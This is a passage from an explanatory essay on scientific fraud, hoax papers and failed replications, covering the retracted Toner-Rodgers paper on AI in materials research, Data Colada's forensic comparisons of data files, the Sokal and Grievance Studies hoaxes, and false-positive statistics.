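His mentors trusted that the company and its data were real. MIT's economists did not discuss whether to look at students' raw data until afterwards. Earlier drafts might have given them reason to ask. Dugan and Lahart compared a version from April 2024 with one from September and found that the number of research teams had fallen from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation that came from AI had fallen from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. These changes called for an explanation but did not prove anything,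 because figures also change between honest drafts, for example when an author corrects a definition. Autor would not say whether he had seen the April draft, though he agreed that the questions were legitimate.

An outsider, Charles Elkan, did ask. He was a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. He thought the tool sounded too good for the time when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025, a week after the *Journal* had published an admiring profile of Toner-Rodgers, Elkan emailed Autor and Acemoglu to question the paper's integrity, and they began to investigate.

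Elkan needed no access to the data for any of this. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, later listed further warning signs in the text:

- The company's researchers were spread fairly evenly over kinds of material that few companies study together.
- Almost every outcome improved, and almost every improvement was statistically significant.
- An economics student had apparently calculated how similar new crystal structures were to old ones, which is hard even for specialists, and had put very different materials on one scale.
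- The resulting graph looked much like one in a paper on drug development that he cited.

These flaws were visible, but materials scientists could spot them most easily, and most early readers were economists. The blogger saw the news coverage in 2024, found the results unsurprising and did not open the preprint. The blogger also compiled the list with hindsight, since the post appeared on the day MIT disowned the paper.

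Meanwhile, Corning had found that someone had registered the web address corningresearch.com, which could have been used to send emails that seemed to come from the company. Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization on 31 January. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address, and it transferred the address to Corning.

Autor and Acemoglu took their concerns to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. The proceedings were confidential, so outsiders continued to trust the paper. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a materials-research workshop on 5 March. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report from 27 March and a European Central Bank publication from 1 April that referred to the paper. Both came out almost three months after Elkan's email.

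In *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on 16 May 2025, MIT finally warned the public that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn, which the author had not requested himself. Autor and Acemoglu added that nobody should rely on the findings. Citing student privacy law, MIT did not publish its committee's conclusions about the author's conduct. It said only that he was no longer at the university.

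Toner-Rodgers gave fellow students a different account that month in a WhatsApp message. He said that he really had obtained data from a large company, and that when the company wanted to pull out, he faked an agreement allowing him to use the data, which he called "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty." If so, the results might still be real. But Corning and 3M both told the *Journal* that they had neither run the experiment nor given him data, and Dugan and Lahart conclude that he appears to have invented the whole study.

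### How Data Colada compares data files

If an earlier copy of a data file survives, investigators can compare it with the published data to see what changed. The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson have made such comparisons well known through their blog, Data Colada. Their best-documented case concerns Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor who often studied dishonesty.

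In a 2020 paper, Gino and two coauthors reported that professional networking felt morally dirtier to people who had just written about their duties than to people who had written about their hopes. Participants rated seven feelings, such as "dirty" and "inauthentic", on a scale from 1 to 7, and described the event in their own words. Harvard's forensic firm had two versions of the data: the responses in Gino's account with Qualtrics, an online survey service, and the file she had posted with the paper.

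*Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) describes how the firm compared the ratings in the posted file with those in the Qualtrics file. The Qualtrics file had no participant numbers, so the firm matched the rows using the short essay each person had written. The ratings differed in 168 rows, and in 104 of these the difference affected the measure of feelings of impurity. In the duties group, 88 people had higher ratings in the posted file, mostly all 2s or all 3s where Qualtrics had all 1s. In the hopes group, 16 people had lower ratings. All 104 changes favoured the hypothesis, which would be extremely improbable if each had been equally likely to help or hurt it. The effect appeared only in the posted file.

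The differences between the two files don't by themselves show which one is genuine. Gino suggested that someone with access to her account might have altered the Qualtrics responses after publication. Simmons tested this by comparing the ratings with the participants' own words, which were the same in both files. One person who called the event "dirty" had given all 7s in the Qualtrics file but all 1s in the posted one. Across the 104 rows, the Qualtrics ratings agreed with the words, while the posted ratings ran in the opposite direction. For Gino's explanation to be right, the participants' real ratings must have contradicted their words, and whoever altered the ratings must have made them agree.

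The three bloggers had flagged suspicious rows before they saw any earlier files, so Harvard's evidence also tested their methods. In the data for a 2012 paper on honesty pledges, they picked out eight participant numbers, mostly because the rows were out of order. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) report in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* that Harvard's firm could not match 11 of the 101 published rows to a research assistant's file. Those 11 included all eight flagged numbers, which would happen by chance about once in a billion.

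In 2023, during the dispute over the 2012 paper, Gino announced that she had found another file, which agreed with the published results. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarizes the report of Harvard's forensic expert. Excel had recorded that someone last saved this file in September 2023, but the computer's catalogue dated it to July 2010. Copying a file can make the catalogue date later than the Excel date, but not earlier, so the expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. Gino swore in an affidavit that the file was genuine, that she had found it among materials from her old office, and that neither she nor anyone acting for her had backdated it.

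Harvard's investigators found that Gino had committed misconduct, journals retracted four of her papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the allegations and sued Harvard. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims that November but emphasized that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she wants him to reconsider one claim. She also argues that Harvard's finding on the 2020 study depended on a timeline of computer files that both sides' experts disputed. Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending.

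Data Colada has since accused her of altering data in a fifth paper. *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026) compares two files from a 2010 experiment in which teams folded T-shirts, and finds different counts for 29 of 159 participants. The research assistant who supplied the earlier file warned that it might contain errors that were later corrected. The direction of the changes therefore matters more than their number, since honest corrections should not consistently favor the hypothesis.

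### Reconstructing the missing file

Dan Ariely, now at Duke University, and Klaus Wertenbroch published a paper on procrastination in 2002. Data Colada had no earlier file for it, so the bloggers reconstructed one. One of the paper's studies compared two sections of a course at MIT. Students with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades than students who set their own. Among those who set their own, students who spread them out did better than those who did not.

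*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) reconstructs how the teacher calculated the final grades. In the section with fixed deadlines, each grade was the average of five components, and everyone got full marks for participation. The same rule reproduced 36 of the 49 grades in the other section. The remaining 13 were off by exact whole numbers, such as 10 points too high or 20 too low. Twelve of these 13 differences supported the claim that spreading out deadlines helps, and without them the claim fails.

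A 2001 version of the paper did not contain the claim about spreading out deadlines, and its test of the difference between the two sections gave a slightly different result. The statistic *t*, which measures a difference relative to the variation in the data, was 2.92 in that version, which matches the recalculated grades, and 3.03 in the published paper, which matches the grades in the spreadsheet. Uri and colleagues conclude that someone altered the grades after the authors first submitted the paper. Wertenbroch still had the original reviews, in which a reviewer had asked for exactly the analysis that the altered grades supported. Schön's referees had also received what they asked for.

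The paper's other study involved 60 students who proofread documents. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) found in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that 18 of the 20 students with a single final deadline had a "twin" with identical scores on all three tasks, always ten places away in the list. People usually round their estimates of how long they spent on a task, and 85% did so in a later replication, but only about 12% of the original students' estimates were round numbers.

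That replication, Hyndman and Bisin's *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026), found that deadlines made a negligible difference to performance. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that the journal's editor did not consider this alone a reason to retract or investigate. She retracted the original at Wertenbroch's request on 2 September, two days after Data Colada's first post. In *Wertenbroch Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139*, Wertenbroch accepts that the data problems invalidate the main findings, though he notes that other studies support the idea that people choose to bind themselves in advance. He says he never had access to the data.

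In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledges "serious anomalies" but says that neither his records nor his memory can explain them. He had earlier suggested that the spreadsheets might not contain the actual data, but Data Colada reproduced the published averages from them. Strong evidence indicates that someone tampered with the data, but nobody has officially determined who.

### Frauds that nobody has found

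The evidence in the Ariely case survived by luck. Kyle Hyndman, one of the replicators, had asked for the spreadsheets as a graduate student in 2006 and kept them. Investigators have much less to compare when fabricators destroy their early files or invent a complete and plausible dataset from the start.

The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Suppose there are 100 careless fabricators and 100 careful ones, and investigators catch 30% of the careless and 3% of the careful. Of the 33 people caught, 30 would be careless. Anyone studying these cases would think that about nine in ten fabricators are careless, when the true share is half. Nobody can correct for this bias, because the real rates are unknown. Fame probably distorts the sample as well. According to The BS Detector, Toner-Rodgers's paper would have slipped through peer review if it had not attracted so much attention, and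 a dull fabricated result may never reach a reader like Elkan.

A much-admired study retracted in December 2026 gives some idea of what harder cases may look like. The economist Michela Giorcelli published it in 2019, about a programme that sent Italian managers to the United States after the Second World War. Cantoni (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, searched the archives she had cited and could not find the records of the firms and people who took part. Giorcelli responded with images of documents from the 1950s, but several showed signs of digital typesetting, and the lettering in one matched a computer font. Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reports that these anachronisms led to the retraction.

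Monasterio, who had once called the study magnificent, argues in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli* (2026) that shared data and code would not have raised any alarm. Finding the fabrication took someone who knew the archives and went to look. Even then, the clearest evidence came from a careless choice of font. Without it, Cantoni would have had only a programme that seemed too small and missing records, which the archives might simply have lost.

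## Hoax papers sent to journals

Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, deliberately filled an article with errors that a student of physics or mathematics should notice, whereas Schön and Stapel tried to keep signs of fraud out of their papers. Sokal sent the article to *Social Text*, a left-wing journal of cultural studies, and the editors printed it as a serious contribution in spring 1996. Three weeks later he revealed the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca*.

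### Nonsense with accurate footnotes

Sokal's 36-page *Transgressing the Boundaries* (1996) is about quantum gravity, a still speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales. Sokal summarized his argument when he revealed the hoax in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*. He had asserted that physical reality itself, and not just our theories of it, is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct". He had also claimed that quantum gravity supports progressive politics and that scientists should subordinate their work to political strategy. He used puns, loose analogies and appeals to famous names in place of real arguments.

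Every work cited in Sokal's footnotes exists, and every quotation is genuine. In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (1997), Sokal explains that he collected the silliest remarks about mathematics and physics he could find by prominent French and American intellectuals, then wrote the nonsense that connected and praised them.

One passage concerns set theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with collections of objects. Sokal wrote that liberal feminists often settle for legal equality and being "pro-choice". Liberal mathematicians, he wrote, likewise settle for the standard axioms of set theory, which include an axiom of equality, and add only the axiom of choice. He then wrote that the mathematician Paul Cohen had proved this framework inadequate for a "liberatory mathematics".

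The comparison consists of puns on "equality" and "choice." The axiom of equality states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. The axiom of choice states that, for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, some set contains exactly one member from each. If the sets are pairs of shoes, the axiom isn't needed, because the rule "take the left shoe" selects one from every pair. For infinitely many pairs of identical socks there is no such rule, and the axiom asserts that a selection exists. This has nothing to do with abortion. Cohen's work was about whether the standard axioms can settle a question about the sizes of infinite sets, which has nothing to do with liberation. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel pointed out these blunders in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the hoax.

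### Why the editors printed it

*Social Text* had no outside reviewers. Its editors decided collectively what to publish, and nobody showed Sokal's article to a physicist. Bruce Robbins, a coeditor at the time, recalls in The Baffler's *Belittled Magazine* that only four of the editors read it, but all four liked it, which was enough to accept it.

Another coeditor, Andrew Ross, gave the collective's reasons in a statement that Windward (1996) forwarded to a mailing list that May. The editors had found the article "a little hokey" and out of date, and would have rejected it if a humanities scholar had written it. But physicists rarely sent them philosophy. They took the article for a sincere, awkward attempt by a scientist to engage with postmodern thought, and wanted to encourage that. They asked Sokal to cut much of the speculation and most of the footnotes. He resisted, and the article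 sat unused for months. Then they planned a special issue on the "Science Wars", a quarrel over how scholars in the humanities and sociology wrote about science, and thought the article would fit.

Ross intended this as a defence, but by his own account the editors published an argument without judging whether it was any good. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal wrote that this explanation, if true, might be more damning than the incident. He also said that parts of Ross's chronology conflicted with the letters and emails he had kept. Robbins, more candid than Ross, admitted in *On Being Hoaxed* that the editors should have consulted a physicist and had let the article through partly because it was "politically convenient".

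The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020) concludes that the case is evidence of the prestige of a physics professor, not of how peer review works, since there was no peer review. That prestige affected other readers too. Steve Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, told *Lingua Franca* that he did not detect the hoax at first. He had noticed that something was wrong but attributed it to a physicist's ignorance of the history of physics.

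### Fish's objection

The literary scholar Stanley Fish, who ran the university press that published *Social Text*, defended the editors in *The New York Times*. In *Professor Sokal's Bad Joke*, Fish (1996) argued that research is a communal activity in which nobody can start from scratch, so researchers must take most of what their colleagues tell them on faith. He said Sokal had packaged his deception so that only a deeply suspicious reader would detect it, and concluded that Sokal, not the editors, had endangered intellectual standards.

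Boghossian and Nagel agreed that referees have to take reports of experiments on trust, but Sokal's paper interpreted published theories, so the editors only had to judge whether the interpretation made sense. His sincerity was irrelevant because the quality of the argument was "fully open to view".

This reply is convincing for the passage on the axiom of choice. Sokal hid nothing that a reader needed in order to reject it, and editors who could not follow the mathematics could have asked someone who could. Fish mentioned that some physicists who took Sokal at his word found his arguments plausible, but he named none of them. If they did, the errors were less obvious than the two philosophers thought. Fish's argument is much stronger for invented data like Stapel's.

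Sokal's conclusions from the hoax became more modest. At first he said it showed that fashionable parts of the academic left had become intellectually lazy. A year later he wrote that "not much can be deduced" from its publication, except that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty. He now based his wider criticism on the paper's quotations, which well-known scholars had published in earnest. His opponents replied that he had misread many of the quoted works or read them uncharitably. Settling that dispute requires reading the works, because the hoax is not evidence for either side.

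Thirty years later, Robbins calls the acceptance "a dumb mistake". He thinks the culture wars of the time made it hard for the editors to concede anything, because their loyalty to their side was stronger than their embarrassment. When Sokal offered *Social Text* an article explaining the hoax, Robbins was the only member of the collective who wanted to print it, and he lost the argument after two three-hour meetings. He believes an essay equating science with power would probably not get enough votes today. He and Sokal later became political allies, and in 2002 they organized an open letter by American Jews opposing Israel's occupation of the West Bank.

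### The Grievance Studies project

Later hoaxers tried to meet the objection that Sokal had fooled only one journal, which had no peer review. In 2017 the mathematician James Lindsay and the philosopher Peter Boghossian (not the Paul Boghossian who had defended Sokal) published a parody of gender studies titled "The Conceptual Penis as a Social Construct". It appeared in a journal that charged authors a fee and did not specialize in gender studies. According to the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2018), Sokal was among the hoax's critics. Lagerspetz adds that Lindsay and Boghossian had tried a specialist journal of masculinity studies without success.

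Lindsay and Boghossian accepted much of this criticism and started again with Helen Pluckrose, the editor of the online magazine *Areo*. They targeted ranked, peer-reviewed journals in gender studies and related fields. They called these fields "grievance studies" because they thought political complaint had replaced the search for truth there. They decided not to pay any journal for publication and to admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked.

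James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose announced the results of their hoax in Areo in October 2018. Journals had accepted seven of their 20 papers and published four of those. The three had abandoned another six as beyond repair, and the other seven were unresolved when exposure ended the project.

Their first attempts were obvious hoaxes and failed. They acknowledge that they were wrong to expect a respected gender-studies journal to publish something like "The Conceptual Penis". After that, they still began each paper with a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical, but they searched the field's literature for work that seemed to support it. Like Sokal, they cited only real publications, so a reviewer who looked up a reference would find it and would have to judge whether it supported the claim.

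Reviewers then helped to improve the papers. The hoaxers used each report to learn what the field wanted, and revised accordingly. One reviewer suggested the new term "transhysteria" for a paper on men's sexual habits and their attitudes to transgender people, and the hoaxers adopted it. Lagerspetz read the correspondence they posted online and found that eleven manuscripts had received 37 reviews, averaging about 1,000 words each, with 97 suggestions for further reading. One reviewer called a revision unusually conscientious. Lagerspetz argues that the project ended up testing how quickly three educated outsiders could learn to write for a neighbouring field with expert help.

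The authors draw a different lesson from the same reports. They say reviewers often wanted more political bias. Some of the comments they quote support this, but others are ordinary good advice. In one paper, four men supposedly watched pornography for more than 2,000 hours and took repeated psychological tests. A reviewer told the authors to remove the statistics because a quantitative analysis of four people made no sense.

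### The dog park paper

The most famous accepted paper appeared in *Gender, Place and Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. Its author was supposedly Helen Wilson of the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative, but neither she nor the institute existed. The paper claimed to be based on nearly 1,000 hours of observing dogs and their owners in the dog parks of Portland, Oregon. It reported that owners were more tolerant when a male dog tried to mate with a female than with another male. It concluded that the parks condoned rape and that the findings offered lessons for training men out of sexual violence.

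Wilson also claimed to have inspected the genitals of just under 10,000 dogs while questioning their owners about sexuality. That works out to about one dog every six minutes for 1,000 hours, on top of watching for incidents and recording how people reacted. Any reader could have calculated this from the paper, but according to the hoaxers, the reviewers questioned only the claim that a "dog rape" took place every hour.

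Lagerspetz found that the reviewers had asked how Wilson collected the data, and the next version described the method in more detail. As in Schön's case, an author who was inventing the evidence could easily satisfy such a request. One reviewer then called it "a wonderful paper", and the editor chose it as one of 12 lead articles to mark the journal's 25th anniversary.

Outsiders already hostile to this kind of scholarship exposed the paper in the summer of 2018. A Twitter account called Real Peer Review drew attention to it, and a writer for the magazine *Reason* found it so absurd that he hoped it was a hoax. A reporter for the website Campus Reform then looked for Wilson's colleagues. Al-Gharbi recounts that the reporter found none, and that the institute's website seemed to have gone up just before the paper came out. None of the doctoral programmes in feminist studies that the reporter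 contacted could confirm that Wilson had been a student.

The journal asked Wilson to prove her identity and published a notice of concern. When a reporter from *The Wall Street Journal* also made contact, the three authors confessed. Nobody had shown by then that the data were false. The researcher's nonexistence was much easier to discover, and a fabricator with a real name and university post would have passed the identity check.

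### What the critics found

Journals accepted seven of the project's 20 papers, but several papers went to more than one journal, so the success rate per submission is lower. In the posted files, Lagerspetz counted 28 submissions and 21 final decisions, two-thirds of which were rejections. Lindsay later said that there had been 48 submissions to 29 journals, apparently including early failures that the files leave out. By that count, journals accepted about 15% of submissions. Al-Gharbi gives 23% because he also counts as successes four papers that editors had asked the authors to revise and resubmit.

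Of the seven accepted papers, three reported invented observations or interviews, three were theoretical, and one was a largely poetic piece that a journal accepted without comments. The hoaxers had written fewer papers with supposed data, however, and al-Gharbi calculates that these were more than twice as likely to be accepted. He also mentions an unrelated hoax, a paper in the journal *Totalitarianism and Democracy* that purported to trace the guard dogs at the Berlin Wall to dogs from Nazi concentration camps.

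Lagerspetz also found that higher-ranked journals were more likely to reject the hoax papers. He compared the journals' impact factors, which measure how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The average was 0.891 for journals that accepted a paper and 1.583 for those that rejected one. This is some evidence that better-known journals reviewed more strictly, but it rests on only 21 decisions. The journals also did not all judge the same manuscripts, because the hoaxers chose where to send each paper and could revise a rejected one before trying another journal.

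The psychologist Geoff Cole asked a more basic question, which was whether the papers contained what their authors later said they did. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, compared the manuscripts with the authors' descriptions in articles and interviews, and found that the papers were consistently milder:

- Pluckrose said on television that the dog park paper proposed training men like dogs, with something like electric collars. The paper itself describes the training as "purely metaphorical".
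- The authors said that another paper recommended making white students sit on the floor in chains. The manuscript suggests inviting students to sit on the floor or wear light chains, and leaves them free to refuse. No journal had accepted it.
- They described an accepted paper as part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with fashionable words switched in. Two plagiarism checkers found almost no overlap, and Cole found only a few general ideas in common, such as a warning against half-measures. A second, rejected paper does contain one passage that closely follows Hitler.

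These findings seriously weaken the claim that journals will publish appalling proposals if the politics are right. Anyone can check them, because the authors posted the manuscripts. Cole suggests that the authors misremembered their own work while hurrying to publish their account, though he admits this is speculation.

Cole is less convincing about how quickly the hoaxers wrote. They had boasted that seven papers in a year would impress a tenure committee. Cole replies that they were doing the work of about 84 academics, because they spent 155 hours a week on the project and an average academic spends under two hours a week writing papers. But the 155 hours also included reading and planning, and Cole says that correcting for background reading would lower his estimate of 84 to somewhere above 50. He is right that they saved a great deal of time by making up data that honest researchers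 would have had to collect.

Cole's findings also help to explain why the papers with data did well. One of the accepted papers described men's behaviour at Hooters, an American restaurant chain with scantily dressed waitresses. The hoaxers said it treated ordinary attraction to women as sinister. But they had invented customers who made violent sexual remarks, and if real customers had talked like that, the paper's conclusions about male dominance would have been fairly reasonable. Boghossian and Nagel's answer to Fish does not apply to this paper, because its main flaw, the invented data, was hidden.

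### The missing control group

The three authors concede that their study was not particularly controlled. To learn whether these journals can tell good work from bad, they would also have had to submit sound papers under equally unknown names. If the journals had accepted seven out of 20 sound papers too, their decisions would have had nothing to do with quality. If they had accepted 15 out of 20, the seven accepted hoaxes would look like the mistakes of a system that usually works. Al-Gharbi expects that sound papers would have done better, since the hoaxers succeeded more often as their work improved, but nobody knows by how much.

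The project can't show that gender studies is worse than other fields either, because the authors did not send comparable fakes to journals in fields such as chemistry or economics. The sociologist Gabriel Rossman pointed out that sociology journals rejected all six papers they received, while journals of gender and cultural studies accepted or asked for revisions to 11 of 15. This could mean that sociologists have higher standards or, as al-Gharbi suggests, that the authors knew much less about sociology, where most leading journals expect quantitative evidence.

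Even without a control group, the hoax by Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian supports the narrower conclusion that seven journals accepted papers the three considered worthless. Some earlier researchers had used proper controls when they sent faulty papers to journals, and they usually withdrew any that editors accepted. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian let four go into print with false data or false authors. Boghossian's university investigated him for experimenting on editors without ethical approval and for falsifying data. Lagerspetz considers the invented results fraud, regardless of what they were meant to prove.

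### Computer science, medicine and physics

In 2005 three graduate students at MIT, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Daniel Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that produces fake computer-science papers. It fills sentence templates with random technical terms, then adds graphs and references. The sentences are grammatical, but the papers are meaningless. A conference in Florida accepted one, "Rooter", without review, and withdrew the students' invitation after they revealed the hoax.

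Other people then used the free program to produce papers without announcing them as hoaxes. The French computer scientist Cyril Labbé searched published conference proceedings for its characteristic vocabulary. By 2014 he had found more than 120 SCIgen papers, which the publisher Springer and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers then began to remove. Sokal had flattered his editors' politics and the Grievance Studies authors had learned their reviewers' language, but the people who submitted SCIgen papers had done neither. Anyone in the field who read a page carefully would have seen that it was gibberish, so probably nobody had read the papers properly.

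The journalist John Bohannon ran a much more uniform test for *Science* in 2013. He wrote a paper about a lichen substance that supposedly slowed the growth of cancer cells, and produced 304 versions with different lichens, cells and invented authors. All had the same flaws. According to the text, larger doses had stronger effects, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells had also been exposed to alcohol, which kills cells, while the untreated ones had not.

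Bohannon sent one version to each of 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors to publish. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, and 49 had not decided. Many of the undecided journals seemed to be defunct. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted a paper whose flaws were visible in the text and figures. Only 36 submissions drew comments about any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

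Bohannon sent every journal essentially the same paper, so he could compare their decisions in a way that the Grievance Studies hoax did not allow. He chose some journals from a respected directory of open-access journals and others from a librarian's list of suspected predatory publishers, which charge authors fees without providing proper review. Among publishers that reached a decision, 45% of those in the directory accepted the paper, compared with 82% of those on the list. He sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results do not show that open-access journals are worse. The results also do not give an acceptance rate for scientific publishing as a whole, because he deliberately included journals with bad reputations.

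The Bogdanov affair is harder to classify because nobody confessed to a hoax. In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who presented science programmes on French television, had copied Sokal's hoax, this time in physics. They had published several papers about the beginning of the universe, including one in the respected journal *Classical and Quantum Gravity*. The brothers denied any hoax and continued to defend their work.

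Many specialists found the papers meaningless. The mathematical physicist John Baez thought the Bogdanovs had strung together the right technical terms without any logic connecting them. In one passage, they claimed that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings is always aligned with the Big Bang. But in standard cosmology the Big Bang happened everywhere, so a pendulum can't point towards it. This error was as easy to spot as Sokal's puns, though few people could judge the more technical parts of the argument.

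Unlike *Social Text*, *Classical and Quantum Gravity* had used expert referees, who recommended publication. Its editorial board later agreed that the paper should not have been published, but the journal did not retract it. By then the brothers' publications had already helped Igor earn a doctorate. His examiners had been unwilling to pass his thesis as it stood and had required him to publish papers in peer-reviewed journals.

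## Published findings that failed to replicate

Unlike fabricators and hoaxers, many researchers publish false results that they sincerely believe, using real measurements and standard statistical tests. This can easily happen when samples are small, researchers have some freedom in how they analyse the data, and journals prefer positive findings. Since about 2010, large teams have repeated hundreds of published studies to find out how common the problem is. In the social and behavioural sciences, only about half of the findings have replicated.

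### How honest researchers produce false positives

Anyone who analyses an experiment has to make many small decisions about the data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, looked at how about 30 articles in a leading psychology journal had dealt with unusual reaction times. Most authors had thrown out responses that were "too fast", but some set the cutoff at 100 milliseconds and others at 300. The cutoff for "too slow" ranged from one second to five. Each of these choices is defensible, so a researcher who tries several and finds that one gives a significant result can easily come to believe it was the right choice.

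The three psychologists, who later started the Data Colada blog, used a simulation to measure how much such freedom matters. They generated 15,000 sets of random data for an experiment with two groups of 20 people and no real effect, then counted how often certain liberties produced at least one significant result. A single planned test would normally produce one 5% of the time.

| Liberty | False-positive rate |
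|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes and test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Take account of gender, or not, in the analysis | 11.7% |
| Run three groups and choose whether to leave one out | 12.6% |
| Choice of outcome and extra people | 14.4% |
| Choice of outcome, extra people and gender | 30.9% |
| All four liberties | 60.7% |

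The more often researchers check their results while collecting data, the more likely they are to find an effect that doesn't exist. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding one person to each group, and gives up at 50 per group will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

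Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how respectable a false result can look. They reported that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others. The *p*-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance alone, was 0.04.

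"False-Positive Psychology" first presents a short report of an impossible result, that listening to a song made students younger. Every statement in the report was true, but the paper later lists what it left out. The researchers had tested 34 students, including some who heard a children's song that the report didn't mention, and had checked the results after every ten or so. They had also asked the students about their politics, the square root of 100 and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner, among other things. Without the report's adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference in age between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.33). The researchers had not invented any data, but a reviewer who saw only the short report could not have discovered these omissions.

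The 61% figure comes from a simulation that assumes no effect exists and that the researcher uses all four liberties every time. Nobody knows how often real researchers do so, and the figure does not estimate how many published findings are false. It is not an upper limit either, because researchers can take liberties that the simulation left out, such as excluding some participants. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), a Replication Index blog post, points out that many later articles cited the paper as a sign of a high false-positive rate in psychology.

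Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) wrote that they and many colleagues had readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to get a significant result. They did not consider these researchers cheats. They wrote that people had thought the practice was wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk", until the simulation showed that it was more like robbing a bank.

More recent evidence shows how much the results of ordinary papers can depend on the choice of analysis. The SCORE project gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. According to the Center for Open Science, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% gave nearly the same numerical result. These analysts had no stake in the outcome, but an author who needs a significant result can pick one from a similar range.

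Small samples add to the problem, partly because they have low statistical power. When power is low, true effects produce fewer significant results, so false positives make up a larger share of all significant results. *The N-Pact Factor* describes a common misconception that power stops mattering once a study has found a significant result.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant (a standard deviation measures how much individuals vary). If the true difference is 0.3, the study can detect it only when chance more than doubles it. Many obvious effects are too small for such studies to detect reliably. Simmons and colleagues found that with fewer than 50 people per group, it is hard to detect consistently even that people who like eggs eat more egg salad.

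Finally, journals and authors prefer significant results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,066 results in a sample of 200 papers, and about 90% were significant. Studies with 50% power would find significant results only half the time even if every hypothesis were true. Unless most of these studies had very high power, many nonsignificant results must have gone unpublished or become significant during the analysis. Suppose 20 laboratories independently test an effect that does not exist, using the usual 5% significance threshold. On average, one will get a significant result by chance, and if only that laboratory publishes, readers will see one honest study with a positive result.

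### How many positive results are true

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) showed that the share of positive results that are true depends partly on the power of the studies and on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with, so readers cannot work it out from the 5% significance threshold alone.

Imagine that a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 50% power and a 5% threshold. The studies detect 50 of the 100 true effects. They also give false positives for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. The field now has 95 positive results, and only 50 of them, or 53%, are true. Ioannidis expresses this as a formula:

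share true = (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α)

Here 1 − β is the power, α is the threshold, and *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses, in this case 100/900.

If selective analysis raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% while power stays at 50%, there are still 50 true positives but now 180 false ones. Only 50 of the 230 positive results, or 22%, are then true. Fixed power is a simplification, because a researcher who tries several analyses will also detect some true effects that would otherwise have missed the significance threshold. In Ioannidis's model, the same proportion of negative results becomes positive whether the hypothesis is true or false. That raises the share of positive results that are true only slightly, to about 58 of 238, or 24%.

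Small samples have a similar effect. If they reduce power to 20%, only 20 of 65 positive results are true, even when nobody analyses the data selectively. The starting odds can matter even more. Ioannidis describes a search through 100,000 genetic variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the search would find six of them, along with about 5,000 false positives.

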